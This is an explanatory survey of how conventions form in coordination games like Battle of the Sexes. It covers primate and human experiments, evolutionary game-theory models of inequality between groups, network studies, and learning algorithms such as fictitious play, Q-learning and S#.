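A monkey that always touches the same side doesn't need to watch its partner. Moeller and colleagues tested whether macaques could follow a partner who changed colours by having two monkeys play with a person who chose red for about 20 rounds, then blue for about 20, and so on. At first both monkeys mostly chose the colour they preferred, but after several sessions they had learned to match the person's choice. One monkey touched the screen about a quarter of a second after the person when the person chose its less preferred colour, and at almost the same moment when both chose its favourite.

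The experimenters then covered part of the screen with a barrier that hid the person's hand but not the face. Both monkeys went back to insisting, although the person still switched colours in the same way. They had been following what they saw in each round and had not learned the schedule.

When these two monkeys played each other again, they behaved differently. In the first session they mostly chose one animal's favourite colour, in the second they alternated between the two animals' favourites in long blocks, and in the third they mostly chose the other animal's favourite. Whichever animal was faster chose its own colour, and the slower one followed. An animal accepted its partner's colour more often when it had a better chance of seeing the partner's choice before acting, with a round-to-round correlation of about 0.64.

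The monkeys' behaviour resembled turn-taking, but they switched roles through a contest of speed. Between blocks, each monkey insisted on its own favourite for a while until one gave way. Among the people who took turns, the faster player led the pair to the partner's favourite about as often as to their own, and pairs usually switched without missing a round. If every switch requires a contest, the two will share only while they are evenly matched. One trained pair is too little evidence to show that macaques in general would compete this way.

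Learning to follow could also put an animal at a disadvantage. When a trained monkey played an untrained one, the pair never took turns. Three of these pairs settled on a colour, and each time it was the untrained monkey's favourite. A player who watches and adapts does well with a partner who shares, but ends up giving way to one who always insists.

### Matching without a conflict

Baboons can form a convention across a whole group when their interests don't conflict. Formaux, Paleressompoulle and colleagues, in *The experimental emergence of convention in a non-human primate*, showed pairs of Guinea baboons two coloured squares at a time and rewarded both animals if they picked the same one. Both colours earned the same reward, so this was a game of pure coordination, much simpler than Battle of the Sexes. The colours came from a set of seven, and the baboons kept changing partners.

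The group solved the problem with a shared ranking of the colours, choosing pink over light blue, for example, and yellow over both. According to CNRS's *Experiment gives rise to social conventions between baboons* (2021), an announcement by the French research agency, the ranking took about three days to develop, and performance hardly dropped when the animals could no longer see each other. AFP's *Baboons can reproduce social conventions to problem solve* (2021) quotes Anthony Formaux as saying the team did not know how the animals had come to agree.

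Formaux and colleagues suggest that reward alone may be enough to produce a convention, without any baboon imitating another or even knowing that it has a partner. If the baboons happen to pick pink slightly more often than light blue, an animal that picks pink is slightly more likely to match its partner and get a reward. It therefore learns to pick pink more often, which makes the others more likely to be rewarded for picking pink too.

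Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, gave the same task to 40 pairs of students. Each session went through all 21 possible pairings of seven colours 14 times. In half of the pairs, the partners could see each other's screens. Half knew in advance that they had to match, while the rest knew only that the score depended on both players' choices.

In the first session, 19 pairs developed a shared ranking. They matched in 90% of rounds on average, compared with 76% for the other pairs. Of these 19, the pairs who knew the goal took longer to develop a ranking, about 151 rounds compared with 70 for those who didn't. Mohan and Biro think that the informed players may have reacted to each other too much. If one picks red and the other blue, each may conclude that the partner prefers the other colour and switch to it, so they fail to match again. A player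 who repeats whatever has worked would avoid this. The explanation is plausible, but the strategies that the players described afterwards did not support it.

Visible screens made the rankings less stable, though they didn't significantly change how many pairs formed one. Pairs who could see each other had the easier option of letting one player choose and the other copy. In a second session, the experimenters switched the conditions. All ten pairs that Mohan and Biro counted as having formed a ranking with hidden screens kept one when the screens became visible. Of the nine that seemed to have formed one with visible screens, three lost it when the screens were hidden, probably because only one of the two players had ever learned it.

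The copying pairs had their own convention, in which one player led and the other followed. This works well for a fixed pair, but in a larger group two leaders or two followers would sometimes meet. A shared ranking avoids this problem because everyone follows the same rule whoever their partner is.

Mohan and Biro also invited people from successful pairs to play again several weeks later with a partner new to the task. Of these 21 mixed pairs, 13 formed a ranking, after about 121 rounds on average, compared with about 175 for pairs of beginners under the same conditions. The returning players brought the idea of ranking the colours, but each pair still had to settle on its own order. Only two of the returning players could remember their old order, and neither passed it on.

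## How whole populations settle on a convention

Two people who always play each other can adopt any rule that suits them. In a large group, people keep meeting strangers, so a rule is useful only once many others follow it. Evolutionary game theory studies how a rule can spread when people copy what works, even if nobody has worked out an equilibrium.

### Copying what works

The most common model of this process is the replicator dynamic, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Biologists use it for animals whose successful strategies leave more offspring, and social scientists for people who imitate those who do well. Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of Cailin O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, use this version:

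new share = old share × (the strategy's payoff ÷ the average payoff).

Suppose a town is full of exes who are paired at random and cannot tell their roles apart. Each person either insists on the better shop, worth 3, or yields and takes the lesser one, worth 2, but both get nothing if they choose the same shop. If 30% of people insist, insisting earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 on average and yielding earns 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Insisting earns twice the population average of 1.05, so the share who insist doubles to 60%. At 60%, both strategies earn 1.2 and the shares stop changing. Any starting mixture of the two strategies leads to the same point.

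These are the proportions of the mixed equilibrium, although nobody has to randomise, because some people always insist and the others always yield. Reaching this stable state leaves the town no better off, since two people who meet still avoid each other only 48% of the time.

The outcome is different if there are two distinguishable populations, such as men and women, and each person meets only members of the other group but copies only members of their own. Suppose 62% of men and 58% of women insist at the start. The men's partners insist slightly less than 60% of the time and the women's slightly more, so men do better by insisting and women by yielding. Each group's shift reinforces the other's, and after six rounds of copying more than 99% of men insist and fewer than 1% of women do. If the starting figures were reversed, the women would end up insisting, so a small chance difference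 at the start determines which group gets the better outcome.

### Who got there first

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread. In a single population of exes, insisting 60% of the time is evolutionarily stable. But animals and people can often do better by using a difference between them that does not affect the payoffs, such as who arrived first.

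Maynard Smith's standard case is a Hawk-Dove contest over territory. Suppose a territory is worth 10 and an injury is worth −20. If one animal insists and the other yields, the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. If both yield, they share the territory and get 5 each. If both insist, each is equally likely to win the territory or be injured, so each averages −5. Without a cue, the population settles at half insisting and half yielding, and each animal averages 2.5.

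Suppose nearly every animal follows the rule from Sugden's model of property, insisting when it is the owner and yielding when it is the intruder. The table shows how other strategies do against this population if each animal is the owner half the time.

| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist as owner, yield as intruder | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always insist | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
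| Always yield | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Yield as owner, insist as intruder | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The ownership rule is stable because no alternative can spread. It can also start from small numbers. In the population without a cue, every strategy averages 2.5, but two animals that both follow the rule average 5 when they meet each other.

The reverse rule is just as stable, but biologists consider it less plausible in nature, where each new owner would soon lose the territory to the next arrival. The model also assumes that ownership reveals nothing about strength. If stronger animals tend to hold territories, intruders may retreat because they would lose the fight, so their retreat is not evidence of a convention.

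### When the cue is a group

Everyone arrives first sometimes, so a rule based on arrival shares out the better role over time, while a rule based on a permanent mark does not. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews models in which people can see which of two groups a partner belongs to and treat the groups differently. The mark can be meaningless, such as being green or yellow.

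The example of the exes can be extended to a town where half the people are men, half are women, and everyone meets at random. Men insist whenever they meet a woman, and pairs of the same gender stay at the mixed equilibrium.

| Rule in the whole town | Men average | Women average |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whoever arrived first insists | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Men insist against women | 2.1 | 1.6 |

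Women do worse than men under the gender rule but better than with no rule, which makes the inequality hard to remove. No woman gains by insisting alone, and men have no reason to give way unless more than 60% of the women they meet insist.

In Chicken, the group that yields would be better off if nobody could tell the groups apart. With Aumann's payoffs, everyone averages 4.67 when players can't tell the groups apart. If men always insist against women and women yield, women get 2 in those meetings, and their overall average falls to 3.33. Women still yield because insisting against a man who insists would get them 0.

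In both games, one player has to get less than the other, so a rule based on group membership has to be unequal. O'Connor also considers bargaining games with a fair option. Two people divide 10 units, each demanding 3, 5 or 7, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. In a single population, the usual result is that everyone demands 5. When there are two visible groups, the population can also settle on a convention in which one group always demands 7 from the other, which demands 3. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and H. Peyton Young simulated a game of this kind and found that equal division was the most common result between groups, but that unequal divisions also kept appearing.

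These inequalities last only if people cannot leave the group that does worse. O'Connor reports simulations in which people could change their mark, and those with low payoffs switched. In other simulations, powerful groups learned to pay attention to marks that were clear and hard to change. This may help explain why societies base such rules on gender or race more often than on clothes.

### The effect of being a minority

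Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* shows that a group's size alone can put it at a disadvantage. If a minority makes up 10% of a population that mixes at random, about nine in ten of its members' meetings are with the majority, while only one in ten of the majority's meetings are with the minority. Minority members therefore learn to deal with the other group much faster. If they learn to make safe, low demands, the majority later learns to take advantage of this. Theorists call this the cultural Red King effect.

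O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, tested the idea with simulated people who remember recent partners and choose the best response to them. When the possible demands were 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the majority was more likely to get the larger share the bigger it was, and at some settings it almost certainly did. When the low demand was only 1 or 2, the effect was weaker and reversed, because low demands then earn so little that fast learners do better to start by demanding more.

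The games in earlier sections also differ in whether they favor a minority that adapts so fast that the majority barely changes in the meantime. In the Battle of the Exes with payoffs of 3 and 2, such a minority learns to insist if fewer than 60% of the majority insist. If every starting share is equally likely, the minority gets the better part 60% of the time. In Chicken with Aumann's payoffs, the threshold is one third, so the minority gets the better part only a third of the time.

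Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, found a similar reversal in simulations of Hawk-Dove with 200 simulated people. Majorities tended to win when fights were very harmful, and minorities when fights did little harm. The result also depended on how people behaved when they first met the other group. The majority won at nearly every level of harm if everyone opened by insisting, while the minority usually won if everyone opened by yielding.

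O'Connor thinks real conditions tend to favour majorities. People with little money have more reason to avoid risk, which makes low demands more attractive to them. Suspicion of strangers also helps the majority. In one set of simulations with a 90% majority, the majority's chance of getting the larger share rose from 20% to about 85% as people became more likely to open with a high demand.

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, looked for the effect in 112 people. Each of 14 sessions had a group of six and a group of two, and people played only against members of the other group. They could ask for 4 or 6 units out of 10, and were not told that there were groups. Over the first 20 of 100 rounds, the two groups asked for 4 about equally often. Over the last 20, the minority asked for 4 69% of the time and the majority 50%.

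The difference grew during play, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. It was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the minority made more low demands in only nine of the 14 sessions. The experimenters also chose payoffs at which they expected the effect to be strong, and left out the equal division that people usually prefer.

### Can these models explain history?

The models show that lasting inequality between groups can arise without prejudice, force or any difference in ability, but not that actual inequality arose this way. The review of *The Origins of Unfairness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes O'Connor's explanations as accounts of how unfairness could have come about. The reviewer considers the objection that these accounts leave out the violence, terror and greed behind much actual oppression, and seem to relieve oppressors of responsibility.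 The reviewer thinks this objection would be unfair to a book that is open about its limits, and replies that privileged people still choose to take advantage of an unfair convention.

O'Connor acknowledges that models of free bargaining do not capture colonial conquest or slavery. Some of the models represent power by giving one group more to fall back on if bargaining fails. That group has less reason to learn to make low demands and tends to end up with more. Watkins and Smead think power and precedent explain most real inequality better than group size does. Under apartheid, for example, a small minority dominated a large majority.

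Watkins and Smead also question O'Connor's claim that gender roles arose to help people divide labour. If people can use any visible trait to decide who does what, gender is not an especially good choice, because two people who meet at random have different genders only half the time. With three equally common eye colours, two people differ two-thirds of the time, and a rule based on relative height would work in every meeting. In 1,000 simulations in which all three kinds of rule could spread, 45% of populations settled on eye colour, 30% on gender and 25% on height.

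Height was the most efficient cue but the least successful, so efficiency alone does not determine which cue spreads. Watkins and Smead conclude that people probably used gender because sex was already noticeable for other reasons. Their conclusion weakens the claim about why gender roles began, but not the claim that these roles can sustain an unequal division.

Such models also figure in a political dispute about institutions that nobody designed. Crooked Timber's *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (2024) discusses Jack Knight, who uses Battle of the Sexes to argue that private actions lead to better results only in special cases. The gender rule among the exes illustrates the problem. It leaves everyone better off than having no rule, but the arrival rule would be better still for both men and women, and copying does not lead people to compare the two.

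### Tipping a convention by mistake

A population that reaches a convention stays there in the replicator dynamic, but it can leave in Young's theory of adaptive play, published in 1993. Each player looks at a sample of recent play, assumes that others will keep behaving the same way, and chooses the best response, but occasionally makes a mistake. Without mistakes, the population would never leave a convention, because every sample would show people following it. But enough mistakes can eventually occur close together to make the other convention look like the better choice.

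Suppose men and women are randomly paired each week to play the couple's game, with payoffs of 3 and 2, and the convention is that everyone goes to the fight. There are two ways to tip it:

- If more than 40% of the men in a woman's sample went to the ballet, her best response is the ballet.
- If more than 60% of the women in a man's sample went to the ballet, his best response is the ballet.

The population moves from the fight to the ballet more easily when the men make the mistakes, even though the fight convention favors them. Women prefer the ballet, so they need little persuasion to go. Moving back to the fight also takes mistakes in 40% of a sample, this time by women. The two conventions are therefore equally hard to leave, and over the very long run the population spends about half its time at each.

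If women value the ballet with company at 4 instead of 3, they switch from the fight once a third of the men they sample have gone to the ballet. Tipping the population back still takes mistakes by 40% of women, so the fight is now easier to leave than the ballet. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the ballet, which is also the risk-dominant equilibrium. Unlike theories that select an equilibrium by reasoning alone, this one explains how a population reaches it, through people responding to samples of past behavior and occasionally making mistakes.

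The mechanism can be extremely slow. Suppose each woman remembers her last ten partners and each man makes a mistake 5% of the time. A woman switches only if at least five of her last ten partners went to the ballet. The chance of this at any given moment is about 1 in 16,000, and it changes only that one woman's choice. O'Connor notes that when mistakes are reasonably rare, her simulated populations almost never left a convention once they were near it. A prediction about the very long run may therefore be little help in understanding a society that has had only a few generations to change.

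### Contracts, and deviating on purpose

Young also applied the theory to contracts, such as those that divide a crop between landlord and tenant. In a contract game, each side names a contract, and both get nothing unless they name the same one. This is Battle of the Sexes when there are only two contracts, but having more allows compromises.

It seems odd that a convention would collapse because the people it favours keep giving up their advantage by accident. Samuel Bowles, Suresh Naidu and Sung-Ha Hwang studied what happens if people deviate only towards contracts that would be better for them. Women would then go to the ballet in protest, but men would never go there by mistake. Shifting the convention from the fight to the ballet now requires more than 60% of women in the samples to insist on the ballet, instead of 40% of men to choose it by mistake.

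With two contracts, this change makes conventions harder to leave but doesn't alter which one lasts longer, though it can with three or more. Suppose employers and workers can choose an equal contract that pays 6 each, one that pays the employer 10 and the worker 4, or one that pays the employer 1 and the worker 10. To compare them, we find the easiest way to reach each contract from the other two and add up the shares of a sample that have to deviate along the way. In the long run, the population spends most of its time at the contract with the lowest total.

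| Contract | Employer, worker | Accidental mistakes | Deliberate deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6, 6 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| Better for employers | 10, 4 | 0.47 | 1.23 |
| Better for workers | 1, 10 | 0.66 | 1.48 |

When deviations are accidental mistakes, the equal contract prevails. Workers get only 4 from the contract that favours employers, so they start to hold out for their own favourite if 29% of employers offer it by mistake. When deviations are deliberate, employers never make that offer. Workers have to demand the equal contract instead, and employers agree only if more than 62.5% of workers do so. Workers give up the equal contract for the one that favours employers if 60% of employers demand it. This threshold is slightly lower, so the unequal contract prevails.

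The same contrast holds when there are many contracts to choose from. Accidental mistakes favour a contract close to Gauthier's solution, which gives each side an equal fraction of its best possible payoff, while deliberate deviations favour Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the payoffs. The long-run prediction therefore depends on why people break conventions, which cannot be inferred from the payoffs.

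The assumption that people deviate independently is also less reasonable when they deviate deliberately. If each woman in the couple's game independently had a 5% chance of holding out, a man who remembers ten partners would have about a 1 in 12 million chance of having met enough holdouts to change his mind. But people who want to change a convention can organise. O'Connor suggests that this helps explain why social change so often involves protest, and why it matters that disadvantaged groups have places to meet and coordinate.

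### Networks of people with opposed preferences

In most of these models, anyone can meet anyone, but real people deal mostly with neighbours, colleagues and friends. Several experiments have tested how the pattern of connections affects the result.

In *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019) had 240 people play Battle of the Sexes in groups of 20. Each person chose blue or yellow and played that choice against all their neighbours in the network. Players earned 10 points for each neighbour they matched on their own favourite colour and 8 for each they matched on the other. Half the group preferred each colour. Every group played 20 rounds on each of three networks. One had random links, one had tight clusters, and one had a few people with many connections.

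The researchers compared people's choices with a computer model in which players start with their favourite and then shift towards whatever would have been best in the previous round.

| Network | Choices the model got right in the last five rounds | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | 59% | Half of the 12 groups had not settled |
| Tight clusters | 76% | Different clusters often chose different colours |
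| A few central people | 96% | Nearly everyone in a group chose the same colour |

The 96% is a median, so it doesn't show that in two groups nearly everyone chose the opposite colour from the one the model predicted. The model was right about the other ten, and random guessing would get at least ten of the twelve right only about 2% of the time. Under the theory, some of the model's low score on the random network is expected, because neither colour has an advantage there.

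The experiment supports the assumption that people respond mainly to what those around them do. It also shows that two conventions can coexist in one population, which cannot last in a model of Battle of the Sexes where everyone meets everyone. However, the researchers tested only one network of each type, so they cannot separate the effect of clustering from the effects of that network's other features.

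### A minority with connections

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) paid 36 students only if they all agreed on a colour within a minute. Each student chose red or blue and could switch at any time, but saw only the choices of their neighbours in the network. Some earned more if the group settled on red, others if it settled on blue. A typical player might get $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other. The students reached agreement in 55 of 81 games.

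In 27 of these games, the experimenters gave the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected people one preference and everyone else the other. The group agreed in 24, always on the colour the minority preferred. Most people started with the majority's favourite, then changed as they saw their well-connected neighbours keep the other colour.

This doesn't contradict the cultural Red King effect, because the minority benefited from its position. In O'Connor's model, members of a small group learn quickly because they keep meeting the majority. Here, each member of the minority made up a large part of what many other people could see. A real minority could be in either situation, so its size alone is a poor guide to how well it will do.

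In the other 54 games, equal numbers of people held each preference, and groups agreed in 31. They agreed in 14 of the 18 games where most of a person's neighbours had the opposite preference, but in only 17 of the 36 where neighbours mostly shared the person's preference or were evenly split. Kearns and colleagues think that people who saw the disagreement early were quicker to try the colour they liked less. People in Broere's clusters were in the opposite situation, since they could match most of their neighbours and ignore the rest.

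The strength of people's preferences also mattered. In 27 of the 81 games, one side stood to earn $1.50 or $0.50 and the other $1.25 or $0.75. The group agreed in 22 of these games, and in 18 of the 22 it chose the colour favoured by the side with more at stake. Risk dominance and Young's theory predict this direction, since that side's payoffs have the higher ratio. When both sides had strong preferences, groups agreed in only 14 of 27 games.

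Students who held out longer for their favourite colour while most of their neighbours chose the other tended to earn more overall, but even the highest earner accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 successful games. Holding out in this way is closer to deliberate deviation than to random mistakes. But the games lasted a minute, and the experimenters scrambled the colours between games to stop a lasting convention from forming, so the results show how a group reaches agreement but not how it later abandons one.

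### When mistakes help

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether random behaviour can free a stuck group. They recruited 4,000 people online and put them in networks of 20. Each person chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. This is an anti-coordination problem without a conflict of interest, since everyone earned more if the group finished sooner.

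Groups often got stuck when two neighbours clashed but neither could improve things by changing colour alone. To get unstuck, someone had to make a choice that looked worse for a while. In some groups, the researchers replaced three people with bots, simple programs that normally chose the colour that clashed least with their neighbours. Some bots instead picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time.

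Bots that acted randomly 10% of the time, and had the most connections, cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103. With them, 17 of 20 groups finished within five minutes, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots. Bots that never acted randomly left groups stuck for longer, and those that did so 30% of the time created too many new clashes. The helpful bots also changed how people played with each other, making well-connected people more willing to experiment and the others less willing.

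Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position did significantly better than having no bots (*p* = 0.015). One result that strong is not very surprising among nine comparisons, although a test across all the conditions also found a difference. The experiment supports Young's idea that occasional mistakes can move a population out of an arrangement that nobody would leave on their own. But everyone in the experiment wanted to leave and needed only a few random moves to find a way out, whereas in Battle of the Sexes half the population wants to stay.

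## Learning algorithms compared with people

People who play each other repeatedly often take turns. Researchers have tried to reproduce this with learning rules, which specify how a player's next choice depends on earlier rounds. Whether a rule can produce turn-taking depends first on what information it stores about those rounds.

### Counting the partner's choices

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the partner has taken each action. The player assumes the partner will choose at random with those frequencies and takes the best response. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes it as probably the earliest learning algorithm for repeated two-player games. The paper also notes that when both players use the rule, they tend to miscoordinate, especially when they need to take different actions.

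Suppose both partners use fictitious play with payoffs of 3 and 2, and both insist on the first evening. Each does best to yield if the other has insisted more than 60% of the time, and to insist if the other has insisted less often than that.

| Evening | How often the partner has insisted | What both do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No record | Insist | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 (100%) | Yield | 0 |
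| 3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | Insist | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 (67%) | Yield | 0 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 (50%) | Insist | 0 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 (60%) | Either is equally good | |

If both players always insist when the two actions look equally good, they never meet, because they insist on the same evenings and yield on the same evenings. The share of evenings on which each insists approaches 60%, as in the mixed equilibrium, so each expects 1.2 per evening but gets 0. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) calls this weak learning, because the players' observed frequencies approach an equilibrium that they never play.

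If the man and woman each tossed a coin when the actions looked equally good, they would have an even chance of meeting on the sixth evening. If they met because he insisted and she yielded, their counts would then favor the same choices, so they would keep meeting. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) reports that this fix guarantees eventual coordination when the players have identical interests. However, it only works if ties occur. With payoffs of √2 and 1, they never do, because the break-even frequency is irrational and no ratio of counts can equal it. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* mentions occasional random actions as another way to escape such loops.

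Even when fictitious play gets the couple to coordinate, one partner gets their favourite every time. Suppose the couple had alternated for a hundred evenings. Each would have seen the other insist half the time, which is below the 60% threshold for giving in, so both would insist on the next evening and miss each other. Anyone who looked at the order of events would easily see the pattern, but fictitious play only tracks how often each partner insisted.

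### Remembering the last round

In *Learning to Take Turns* (2003), Peter Vanderschraaf and Brian Skyrms studied what they considered the simplest extension of fictitious play that can recognise patterns. For each possible outcome of the previous round, each player keeps a separate count of what the partner did next. If the couple meet at the fight and then at the ballet, each records that the partner went to the ballet after the fight. If they then return to the fight, each records that the partner went to the fight after the ballet. From then on, alternating is the best response to these records, and each evening they alternate adds to the evidence for doing so.

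Vanderschraaf and Skyrms show that players using this rule can start taking turns spontaneously. But a couple who happen to stay at the ballet twice in a row may instead learn to stay there for good. Two players with identical starting beliefs and no randomness would still move in lockstep, so the rule needs some initial difference between them.

*Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes* (Andalman and Kemp, 2004), a student project, describes a learning algorithm that models its partner as switching between two hidden states. The algorithm took turns with both a copy of itself and human partners.

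Q-learning, the most common simple form of reinforcement learning, needs no beliefs about the partner. The agent keeps a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in a new situation *s*′, it updates the score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here α is the weight on new experience and γ is the weight on future rewards. The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

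An agent that doesn't remember the last round can't tell one round from another, so it has only one score for insisting on the better shop and one for yielding. Suppose two such agents have been taking turns and the discount factor γ is 0. Insisting has been earning 3 and yielding 2, so both agents go to the better shop and collide. They keep colliding until the score for insisting falls below 2, and then they both go to the lesser shop. Exploration eventually sends them to different shops, after which each sticks with whatever worked. Raising γ doesn't preserve the turn-taking, because it adds the same future reward to both scores.

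An agent that remembers the last outcome can learn to yield after getting the better shop and insist after getting the lesser one. Once both agents follow this rule, neither gains by breaking it. But they still have to discover the pattern, and letting the same ex get the better shop every day is just as stable. The simulated robots of Freire and colleagues also remembered the last outcome, but most pairs did not settle into a convention.

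### Learning whole plans

Another approach is to let agents learn sequences of actions. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, compared such a model with pairs of people at the California Institute of Technology. Each pair played one match of 40 rounds. In one version, each player got 15 from their favourite outcome and 9 from the alternative. In the other, one player got 20 and 9, and the other got 17 and 10.

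Some pairs saw both players' payoffs, while others saw only their own. Each of the four conditions had about 20 pairs. Players could choose any number from 0 to 1, and intermediate choices earned intermediate payoffs, but most players ended up at the extremes.

In the model, which Arifovic and Ledyard call individual evolutionary learning, each agent carries a collection of plans, such as "insist, then yield". The collection changes after every round:

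1. Each plan moves forward one step, so that its first action becomes its last.
2. A few plans change at random.
3. The agent builds a new collection by repeatedly drawing two plans and keeping the one that would have earned more against the partner's actual choices.

The agent follows one plan to its end and then picks another, favouring those that would have earned more. When plans could be only one round long, 96% of simulated pairs settled on a single outcome and none alternated. Two-round plans made alternation possible, but only 5% of pairs alternated, compared with 40% of people who had the same payoffs and could see both players' rewards. With plans of up to four rounds, only 1% of pairs alternated, and 62% settled on neither alternation nor a single outcome.

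Arifovic and Ledyard noticed that human pairs often began alternating because one player did so from the start and the other caught on. So they added "inspired" agents, whose initial collection contains only the alternating plan. With equal payoffs, 91% of pairs with one inspired agent alternated, but only 61% of pairs with two. Two inspired agents both start by insisting and then both yield, so their moves have to fall out of step before the plan works.

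They then chose the share of inspired agents that best matched the human results in each condition. The table gives the percentage of human pairs, with the model's percentage in brackets.

| Condition | Inspired agents | One outcome | Alternating | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs, both visible | 25% | 30 (40) | 40 (41) | 30 (19) |
| Unequal payoffs, both visible | 18% | 55 (44) | 40 (32) | 5 (24) |
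| Equal payoffs, in the dark | 15% | 52 (51) | 29 (28) | 19 (21) |
| Unequal payoffs, in the dark | 0% | 65 (64) | 5 (6) | 30 (30) |

The model matched people's play very closely when players could not see both payoffs, and less closely when they could. But with only 20 pairs, a single pair makes a difference of 5%, so the experiment could hardly have ruled the model out. Arifovic and Ledyard estimate that even in the worst-fitting condition, about one simulated session in nine would have been at least as far from the model's average as the human result was.

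The best-fitting share is 15% in one dark condition and 0% in the other, which is also odd because players in the dark could not tell at the start whether the payoffs were equal. Arifovic and Ledyard suggest that some people assumed equal payoffs and gave up on alternating sooner when the payoffs were unequal. They acknowledge that the model explains the results after the fact and does not predict how many people will think of alternating or where they get the idea.

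### An algorithm that plays with people

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) had people play games with an algorithm. They first compared 25 algorithms across the full range of two-by-two games. Fictitious play had the second-highest average payoff in games of 100 rounds but fell to fourteenth in games of 50,000. S++ performed best overall. It computes a set of strategies from the payoff matrix before play begins, including alternating between two outcomes, and offering a fair deal while punishing a partner who breaks it.

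S++ chooses among the strategies that could earn at least its current aspiration, the average payoff it considers achievable. After following one for *m* rounds and earning an average of *R*, it updates the aspiration:

new aspiration = λ*ᵐ* × old aspiration + (1 − λ*ᵐ*) × *R*,

where λ is between 0 and 1. In Chicken, two copies of S++ first try to bully each other and then switch to fair strategies when this fails. Against a program that always bullies, S++ learns to give way.

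S++ did not reliably cooperate with people, so the researchers added messages and called the result S#. S# uses a fixed list of phrases to announce its plans, praise, threaten and forgive. It also takes its partner's proposals into account, but gives them less weight if the partner fails to act on them.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma without being told whether their partner was a person. *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) gives the payoffs for the Alternator Game, in which each player has three actions. The game has two pure equilibria, each giving one player 70 and the other 35, so players who alternate between them average 52.5. They can average 70 by alternating between two other outcomes, which give one player 100 and the other 40, but the player due to get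 40 could get 70 that round by switching actions. Taking turns therefore requires more restraint than in Battle of the Sexes. In the paper's version of Chicken, each player gets 84 if both yield, and a player who insists alone gets 100, so cooperation again means passing up a gain.

Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated even more often, and without messages they still cooperated about as often as people did with them. These figures combine the three games, so they don't show how much messages help in Chicken alone.

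Crandall and colleagues trace the difference to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after it was established, which almost always cost them money, and many broke their promises. S# rarely did either. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises as consistently as S# did.

Messages seem to be essential when S# plays with people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people without messages. Their tone may matter too. Oudah and colleagues tested several styles of message on 96 volunteers and had the most success with an algorithm that learned quickly, explained itself, and followed Dale Carnegie's advice to praise people and avoid criticising them.

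S#'s designers included alternation among its strategies, so the comparison doesn't show that S# learned to take turns from experience. In that respect, S# resembles an inspired agent in Arifovic and Ledyard's model.

### When more than two people compete

In a market-entry game, several players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that is profitable only if few enough do. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, experiments by Amnon Rapoport and others in 1998 found that the number of entrants came close to the efficient level, although individuals remained hard to predict. Learning models tend to predict that players who enter when there is room learn to enter again and the others learn to stay out, until the group is divided into permanent entrants and permanent outsiders. A model can therefore predict the number of entrants correctly but be wrong about which players enter.

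The El Farol Bar Problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, has the same structure. People decide each week whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Attendance can look well coordinated even if the same people always get the uncrowded evenings.

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group of *n* gains *v* if at least one person pays a cost *c*. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person holds back with a probability *q* that makes volunteering and waiting equally good:

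*v* − *c* = *v*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q* = (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member bears a cost. If the cost is a quarter of the benefit and everyone volunteers with the same equilibrium probability, a group of two should have no volunteer 6% of the time, and a group of five 18% of the time. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested this prediction in 2017. People did volunteer less often in larger groups, but those groups ended up without a volunteer less often, not more. Adding random noise to the equilibrium accounted for the reversal. A learning rule that reinforces success could instead leave a fixed group with one regular volunteer, who would gain nothing by stopping if the others still didn't volunteer. This would be efficient but unfair, and taking turns would spread the cost.

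### Measuring who wins when

Papadopoulos and colleagues developed measures that detect whether players really take turns. In their Honey-Jar Game, agents race for a single prize. An agent that arrives alone gets a reward of 100, agents that tie get a smaller reward, and if all of them tie, they get nothing.

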